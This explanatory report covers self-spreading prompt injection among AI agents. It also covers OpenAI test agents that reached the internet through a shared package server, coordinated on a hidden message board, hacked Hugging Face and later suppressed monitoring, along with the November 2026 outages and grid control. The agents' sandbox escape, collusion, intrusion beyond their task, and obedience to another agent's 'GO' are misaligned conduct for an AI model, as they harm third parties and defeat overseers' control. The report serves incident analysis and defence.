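*AgentWorm* provides much better estimates of the chance of success, but it assumes the number of contacts. With five contacts per cycle, its success rates give between 2.0 and 4.2 new cases per cycle for each infected agent. It projects an outbreak among 40,000 agents from these figures, but nobody has observed one. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice odd requests. But their figures count only the new cases in one cycle, and an agent that stays infected for many cycles causes more.

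In the projection, even cleaning half of the infected agents every cycle leaves 37% to 58% of them infected in the long run, depending on the model, because the worm can reinfect cleaned agents.

### Network shape

Studies of network shape mostly agree that messages and errors spread further when more agents read one another. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured how unsupported claims spread under adversarial conditions. Without a defence, R was 0.86 in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many. These values fall on either side of the threshold of 1. Adjusting the agents' interactions according to how much they spread unsupported claims kept R below 1 in every network tested.

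*Contagion Networks* (2026) found a similar difference in how agents spread preferences picked up from an evaluator, which are subtler than errors. Among three copies of one DeepSeek model, a preference faded as it passed along a chain but grew when all three agents read one another. Lee and Tiwari found that self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier messages. With a full shared history, an agent could still pick up the attack even if the agent just before it had ignored it.

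With fewer links, an agent that sees only its neighbour's last message is harder to infect, but it also has less evidence for spotting its neighbour's mistakes. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, by contrast, each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer. The studies measured false claims, preferences and attacks in different ways, so their numbers can't be combined into one estimate of the best network shape.

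### Mixed models

The evidence on whether mixing models helps is conflicting. Jamshidi and colleagues' mixed chain ended with a lower hallucination score (0.27) than one model revising its own answer (0.37), although LLaMA's place at the end of the chain may explain some of the difference. In *Contagion Networks*, every combination of different models amplified the evaluator's preferences, while the chain of identical models damped them. One possible explanation is that a different model can recognise a factual error that the first model missed, but has no correct answer against which to check a preference.

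Using a mix of models across a network slows a worm but does not necessarily stop it. Suppose half of the agents use the most vulnerable model in *AgentWorm*, against which the worm had a success rate of 84%, and half use the most resistant, against which it had 40%. The average success rate is 62%, so an infected agent with five contacts per cycle still causes 3.1 new infections. The average would have to fall below 20% for each infected agent to cause fewer than one. Diversity would help much more against a message that works on only one model, but all five models in the study were vulnerable to the same worm.

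### Limits on messages

Message limits have the least evidence behind them. Limits on actions ended the Microsoft loop, but only after all six agents had given away their data. Microsoft Research recommends limiting message hops and rates and quarantining suspicious messages, but it did not test these measures. On rate limits, *AgentWorm* calculates that if operators clean half of the infected agents each cycle, the infection dies out when each agent contacts one other per cycle but persists when each contacts two or more. Running agents' tools in an isolated container, which restricts what the tools can change, stopped the paper's worm in every trial.

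A limit on hops works well only if each agent has few contacts. With R = 2, a message that can be forwarded three times reaches at most 15 agents on average, including the first. With R = 4.2, the same limit allows 97. The platform would also have to keep the count itself and attach it to the task rather than the text. Otherwise, an intermediary that rewrites a request, as in the hidden relay, would reset the count to zero. In the Microsoft test, a limit of three forwards would still have let the message reach four of the six agents.

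## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up its cybersecurity tests to prevent agents from exchanging messages, which Microsoft's platform was built to allow. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests found a way to communicate anyway, reached the internet and, without any person directing them, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

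In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three researchers, from the nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In its own technical report, published the same day as theirs, 26 August, OpenAI reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the platform's users.

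### The test and its network

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous cybersecurity work. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The ones in this test had no direct internet access.

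Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran a package server, Artifactory, that fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the sandboxes. Many sandboxes logged in with the same credential. The server stored what its users wrote and did not hide one user's activity from another.

OpenAI had drawn its trust boundaries around the individual sandboxes, but all 1,200 agents could write to one server and read what the others wrote there. Any two agents could therefore communicate, which gives 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs. A network plan would have shown only the connection between each sandbox and the server.

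About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

### From one agent to another

The first message, written on 12 May during a training run, was unrelated to hacking. An agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. They used the credential that OpenAI had given them and did not need to exploit any flaw.

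OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase this message board. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new sandboxes. Two days later, an agent with an impossible task found that it could still create folders on the server and put a request for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Deleting the messages did not undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier board was in use, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. Over one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common. A clean server would have restored the system to its earlier state if it had been running an ordinary program, but training had changed the model.

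The board made each agent's discoveries available to all the others. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials already exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness that made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

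Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active on the board in this period. If one post had recruited 90% of them, its reproduction number would have been about 480, compared with 1 for the loop in Microsoft's test. The real figure must be lower, because later posts and direct requests also recruited agents. Unlike the self-copying messages in the earlier experiments, these posts could reach every reader without being forwarded, so a limit on hops would not have slowed their spread.

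Posts also outlasted the agents that wrote them. The agent that started the July board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

### From the sandbox to the internet

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package server, which was allowed to make outside connections.

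Agents had first used the server this way on 26 May. When OpenAI rebuilt it in July, staff closed the weak points they knew about. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but agents found another way through less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. This application was a more convenient base for the attack than the package server. Modal told OpenAI that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

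### Into Hugging Face

The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker on the afternoon of 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system.

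The agents appear to have been careful not to break anything. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent only ever asked the company's cloud to simulate destructive commands, not to carry them out. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have used the same access to delete the data.

Two events slowed the attack, and OpenAI did not knowingly cause either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

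Hugging Face's investigators then asked two of Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the attack logs. Both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, which triggered safeguards of the kind that OpenAI had switched off. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the investigators instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Reports differ on the number of other victims. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the Modal customer and an account at one unnamed service. A week earlier, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had put the number of unnamed services at four.

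### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

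The attack was also unnecessary, because within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended weakness, and they expected the scorer to apply it. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so submitting the flags would have been enough to pass. As with the outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment, no agent in the group could easily test the false belief.

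Impossible tasks were a major cause of the search. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which conflicts with OpenAI's figure because models should have solved none of those tasks. The estimate may be too high, or models may have reached some correct answers in unintended ways.

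Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it. The message fits the definition of prompt injection, even though no outside attacker wrote it.

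The figures on motive are rough. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label them and did not check the labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

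### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes on the package server and reached the internet through it | A team noticed both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board and advised that the run did not have to stop |
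| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, which went down | Responders found that agents had taken it over, then rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 19–20 July | Took over a cluster at OpenAI | Responders followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

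The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. OpenAI says only that a team knew, and that the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or of what communication between agents might mean. On-call staff had identified the board eight days before those leaders opened their investigation. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach the leaders.

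Without it, the outage looked like a break-in at one server, so staff responded to it as one. They closed the route to administrator access, replaced the server and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw. These steps were sensible, but they did not stop the agents from looking for another route as soon as the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, also did not run on these tests.

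Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. The companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

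The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. These agents ran on a different internal model from the one used in the Hugging Face attack. Some got back into the package server using material that earlier agents had left there.

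### Whether anyone had accepted the risk

OpenAI's published account contains no sign that anyone with the authority to accept the risk knowingly did so. The team that saw the board in May knew about the problem, but OpenAI has not said whether that team could have halted the training. The on-call staff in June also knew about the board, and their advice let the run continue, but advice from on-call staff is weak evidence that the company had accepted the risk. By 7 July, someone had the authority to approve a restart. If that person knew only what the leaders handling the outage knew, they approved a restart on a repaired server without knowing that a group of agents had learned to work together, so the approval did not cover that risk.

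OpenAI did choose to run capable models without their usual safeguards and to trust the sandbox to contain them. In its report, it describes the sandbox's controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on what it understood of the threat at the time.

The company's formal process may not have required anyone to consider more than that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessment to released models, but only in some cases to internal ones, so a research prototype in a test could have fallen outside it. Hugging Face, which bore much of the harm, had no part in any of these decisions.

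### OpenAI's new threat model

OpenAI concludes that defenders should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time, and are limited by the attention of individual attackers. Agents can pursue many routes at once and combine weaknesses that seem minor when assessed separately. In this case, a package server that stored its users' files, a shared login, and a stranger's exposed password together gave the agents most of a route into another company. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and considers this a near-term threat.

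The second lesson is that safeguards must be independent of each other. The sandbox and the block on outside connections were separate controls, but both left the same server open, so the agents could get past both through that one server.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from its sandboxes. High-risk tests can no longer reach the internet through another service, except for a tightly controlled cache of web content. Two separate layers now restrict network traffic, and neither a test nor a compromised service should be able to change them. OpenAI also uses its own models to look for gaps, because a network may become insecure after staff have checked it.

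### Who can stop a run

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. It now also requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

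A response within an hour would have been fast enough on 19 July, when agents began to read the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. But it would have been too slow for some steps of the Hugging Face attack. On 11 July, Hugging Face's own credentials appeared on the board only 26 minutes after data from one of its servers was first disclosed. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

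OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so a different kind of attack would be a fairer test. The monitors also have to keep working, and in October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

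The company also paused some training for two weeks. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### With the safeguards switched on

The 700 attackers are a poor guide to how customers' agents behave. Most ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI had asked them to hack something, given many of them impossible tasks and let some work for days. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

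If the safeguards cut the chance that an agent attacks infrastructure from one in 100 to one in 10,000, Wu and colleagues' formula still gives a 63% chance of at least one attack in a group of 10,000 independent agents. If the agents share a message board, the others can use whatever a single attacker discovers. Their own safeguards should make them less likely to do so, but OpenAI has published no test of a large group with both safeguards and a message board.

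The communication began with a missing file in an ordinary training exercise and required no hacking task or attacker. Any company that lets many agents write to one package server, wiki or shared folder has a similar hidden link between those agents, whatever model it uses. The attack is much better evidence of what capable agents can do with such a link than of how often they will do it.

The evidence is more direct for AI developers' own research. Developers need to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, and they do this on networks connected to other systems.

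### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of misleading the public about its safety. He also argues that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community at large. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

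According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The orders to change its practices could cost the company far more.

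OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added since July.

Bonta calls the attack foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". But it says the leaders in charge in July did not know about the message board, so the case may depend partly on whether the company counts as knowing what a team saw in May.

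## The outages of November 2026 and the rush to patch

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at finding weaknesses in software. Companies and governments use similar models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they have to repair those weaknesses before attackers find them. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures disrupted email, flights, bank payments and a classified intelligence network. Some officials blamed hurried repairs.

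### Microsoft's email outage

Reports differ on when the first outage began. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates it to 11 November, but Microsoft's final report (2026) dates it to 12 November. *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026), a summary of that report, puts the outage between 16:20 UTC on 12 November and 16:10 UTC the next day. Time zones can't explain the difference, because 11 November had ended everywhere by 16:20 UTC on the 12th.

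The outage mainly affected Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and the parts of Teams, SharePoint and Copilot that depend on it. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. Some regained access before the full 23 hours and 50 minutes had passed. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes email returning after nearly 18 hours.

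Connections to Exchange Online pass through a group of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows update made specifically for these servers. Under heavy load, the update made a server's processor cores compete for the same internal resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem is milder (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

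The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then three conditions coincided. Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of use, and North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. According to the final report, the gateway would have coped with all three conditions without the defect.

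With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic, since 1/0.86 is about 1.16. When a server stopped responding, automatic rerouting sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then failed as well. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region did not work. This was an overload cascade like those in Motter and Lai's model, but the spare capacity α was smaller than Microsoft believed, because the defect kept the newer servers from using their full nominal capacity.

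Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers wrote an update that restored the old code, began to install it 15 hours after the outage started, and brought the servers back in batches. A staged rollout in July would have caught the defect only if an early stage had included newer servers under unusually heavy load.

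Exchange Online can't switch to a different gateway, "for scale reasons". Microsoft therefore knew its email service depended on this one, but didn't know the July update had weakened the gateway. The customers who lost their email had no say in that design.

The outage also weakened defences against malicious email. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), Microsoft was slower to remove malicious messages after delivery because its systems lacked current information about threats. Some users who opened a protected link could skip the safety check.

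### The ground stop

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., ending the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

According to the FAA's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised old equipment and disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to pilots and track aircraft, and all of the approximately 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

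The flood was only 200 to 250 attempts per second, and it came from inside the network. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones.

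Sources initially told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash, according to *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that on 30 November L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made worse. However, an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said that investigators had not settled on a cause, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

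The FAA attributes the failure to its ageing network, not to its modernisation work. L3Harris's account makes the two hard to separate, because the switch to fibre was part of replacing the old network. L3Harris had completed more than 70% of the switch, so old and new equipment had to work together. A network in that state contains temporary combinations of equipment that engineers may never have tested.

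### The other four outages

The details of the remaining outages come from *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Deutscher, Walker, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The NSA is the National Security Agency, the US agency responsible for electronic spying.

| Organisation | Date | Duration | Effects | Stated cause |
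|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | No figure given | Delayed transactions, including some with other banks | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | 30 minutes | Pilots' applications offline, fewer than 150 flights affected | A technology problem |
| Apple | 17 November | No figure given | Interruptions to the App Store, Apple Music, iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
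| NSA | 17 November | No figure given | Internal network for classified information offline | The network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance" |

These explanations are much less detailed than Microsoft's or the FAA's. A software bug or an internal update may or may not involve a security fix.

### Whether the outages were attacks

None of the organisations called its outage an attack. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said officials had looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks. Companies and officials have reasons to be reassuring, but the way each failure ended also fits an internal fault. Microsoft's service recovered after engineers restored the old code, and the FAA's network stabilised when L3Harris blocked two sites. An attacker who knew about Microsoft's defect could have triggered it with extra traffic, but Teams and the American working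 day are enough to explain the load.

Little public information exists about the other four outages beyond official statements. Later in the month, reporters learned of a real attack on an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. A source who spoke anonymously told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that the breach had no effect on classified information. The attack doesn't explain any of the outages.

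Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. Microsoft replied that "AI / agents" had not caused its outage, and none of the other organisations' explanations mentions such a system.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

Downdetector recorded three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the typical five, although six failures in six days look connected. It received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, according to Walker. But that total counts complaints, and one failure at a service as large as Microsoft's can produce many of them.

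Chance alone produces clusters of outages. If major outages happen at random, averaging five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more, or roughly six weeks a year. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

The known causes also have little in common. Microsoft's gateway failed because of a defect in its own version of Windows, and the FAA's network because of its routers. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, reports that officials saw no relation between the two. This makes a common-mode failure unlikely for the two largest outages. A shared pressure to install security fixes quickly could still make outages more frequent everywhere, without one causing another.

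### The evidence for hurried fixes

The evidence linking the outages to security fixes is strongest for the NSA. In October, an alert warned of flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, told Fox News on the record that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" after the patching that followed.

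The NSA mentioned scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with this, since staff often install patches during maintenance. But scheduled maintenance does not suggest haste, and at least 17 days had passed since the alert. Clayton's statement is good evidence that patching caused the outage, but weaker evidence that the NSA skipped tests it would normally have run.

The evidence about the banks is more indirect. Three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI when speaking to members of Congress. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and banking outages to botched patches. The two accounts may not be independent, because Warner's office could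 have learned of the cause from the same talks. JPMorgan has publicly blamed only a software bug. A patch may well have introduced the bug, but the bank has not said so.

The evidence is weaker still for Microsoft. Its denial rules out an AI agent as the cause, but the July update could still have repaired a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft had not told reporters what the update was for. July was a record month for its security fixes, but the timing could be a coincidence. Microsoft also did not release the update untested, although it ran the load tests on the wrong machines.

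Nothing published connects the FAA's outage to a security fix, so the evidence does not support Clayton's broader statement that the recent disruptions happened because companies were patching on a much larger scale. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that cascading failures are decades old and do not need AI to explain them. She is right about the mechanism at Microsoft, but whether AI has made the initial faults more common remains an open question.

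### Why the number of fixes rose

In October 2025, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 security flaws. Stanciuc reports that the October 2026 update fixed about 1,400. Most of the increase came after March 2026, when Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 84 fixes. Petri's *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2026) counted just over 200 in June, and Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 in July. That brought the running total for 2026 above the total for any earlier full year.

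AI models can search far more code for flaws than human researchers can. Attackers have similar tools, so a company that finds a flaw in widely used software has to assume somebody else may find it soon. The startup Calif, for example, used AI to help find a flaw in the programming language Java. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and on 17 November the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install it.

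Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the update to see which code changed and work out what was wrong with it. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models and agents for this kind of work, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Once a fix is out, the flaw is more dangerous to everyone who has not installed it, and faster analysis by AI leaves them less time to do so.

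Testing has not sped up as much. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully. More staff can install more fixes, but each fix still has to work with everything else on the network. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Reviewers under Amazon's reported approval rule would have had the same difficulty.

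### What more changes do to the odds

Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, and the changes are independent. The chance of at least one outage from n changes is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each change independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is 16% for 170 changes and 75% for 1,400. The expected number of outages rises from 0.17 to 1.4. To keep the chance at 16% with 1,400 changes, engineers would have to cut the risk of each change to about 0.012%, or one in 8,200. If less testing doubled the risk to 0.2%, the chance of at least one outage over 1,400 changes would be 94%.

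The 0.1% is invented, and the calculation probably exaggerates the risk to any one organisation. Few organisations use every Microsoft product, and Microsoft repairs some flaws in its own online services, where customers have nothing to install. It also combines many fixes into one update. If 1,400 fixes arrived in 14 updates and each update had a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the total chance would be only 1.4%. An update with 100 fixes is likely to be riskier than a single fix, so the true figure would lie between 1.4% and the earlier estimate.

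Assuming that changes fail independently can also make the estimate too low. Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause a failure together, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of changes. Going from 170 changes to 1,400 raises the number of pairs from 14,365 to 979,300, or about 68 times as many. Microsoft's July update did no visible damage until it coincided with a shift in traffic and a loss of capacity.

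The formula also gives every outage equal weight, so United's 30 minutes count as much as Microsoft's day. And it assumes that a bad change causes visible problems immediately. ManageEngine's *Known issues in Microsoft Patches* lists a side effect of the Windows updates of 13 October 2026. Certain connections between databases could stay open after a query had finished. They accumulated as more queries ran, so a short test might miss the problem.

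### Patching now or testing first

An untested fix can cause an outage, but delaying a fix can give attackers time to exploit the flaw. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began while the company was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw. How long to wait before deploying a fix depends on how likely an outage and an attack are, and how harmful each would be.

Suppose a fix has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage if staff install it immediately, and a 0.02% chance if they test it for a week first. Suppose also that a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage. Waiting is then better only if the chance that an attacker uses the flaw during that week is below 0.008%, or one in 12,500. If a break-in cost the same as an outage, the limit would be 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

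A public website with a flaw that attackers are already using is far above both limits, so its owner should install the fix immediately. A machine that outsiders can't reach may be below both. There is often time for more testing on an internal classified network than on a public website, unless an intruder is already inside. Treating all 1,400 fixes as equally urgent wastes testing time on flaws that matter little and encourages staff to skip testing the changes that could do the most damage.

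A staged rollout over one day is a compromise. It leaves most machines exposed for one day instead of seven and can still catch faults that appear quickly. Slow faults, such as the accumulating database connections and Microsoft's July defect, would still get through. For those, operators need a way to reverse one old change without removing everything they have installed since. Microsoft had to develop one during its outage.

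Avoiding outages and avoiding break-ins are only partly opposed aims. Microsoft's outage slowed the removal of malicious email, so a fix that causes a failure can also create a security problem. This makes careful testing somewhat more valuable than a simple comparison of costs suggests.

### Whether the surge will pass

Steinhauer expects the number of discoveries to rise to a peak, then fall as companies repair the underlying problems in their software. He compares the present disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is a nuisance but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

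A fixed body of code contains a limited number of flaws. If AI found a fifth of the remaining ones each month, the number found per month would fall by about two-thirds in five months. But code changes all the time, and engineers write it faster with AI. Monthly discoveries would then level off at the rate new flaws appear, and some of the fixes would add flaws. Microsoft's counts were still rising steeply in October, with no sign yet of a peak. Better models may also find flaws that current ones miss, which would start the rise again.

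If Steinhauer is right, temporary staff and a period of more frequent outages may be a reasonable trade for safer software. Otherwise, the temporary arrangements become permanent, and organisations will need tests that run as fast as the search for flaws. AI can help write and run such tests, but Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than fixing them.

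## AI in the control of electricity grids

When a power line overloads, grid operators may have only minutes to choose a response, and a wrong choice can cause the blackout they are trying to prevent. Researchers are training AI to help with these decisions, so far mostly in simulation.

### How a grid cascades

When automatic switches disconnect, or "trip", a line, its power moves almost instantly to other lines and can overload them, as in Motter and Lai's model. The other lines take unequal shares because more power flows along paths that resist it less.

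Suppose three lines supply a city with 1,000 megawatts. Line A carries 300, B carries 400 and C carries 300, and each has a limit of 550. If A trips and 60% of its power moves to B, B carries 580 and C carries 420. B is now overloaded. If B also trips, C has to carry all 1,000 megawatts, so it fails and the city loses power.

Operators can prevent this by changing the connections inside a substation. If the change moves 80 megawatts from B to C, each carries 500 and both are safe. Engineers call this topology control, and it costs almost nothing. Operators can also pay power stations to change their output, or cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

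An overloaded line heats up and sags. If it touches a tree, a protective device called a relay detects the short circuit and disconnects the line. A relay can also wrongly detect a short circuit when the load is very heavy. In both cases, disconnecting the line protects it but shifts its power onto neighbouring lines. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1 security. To follow this rule, they have to know which components they have already lost.

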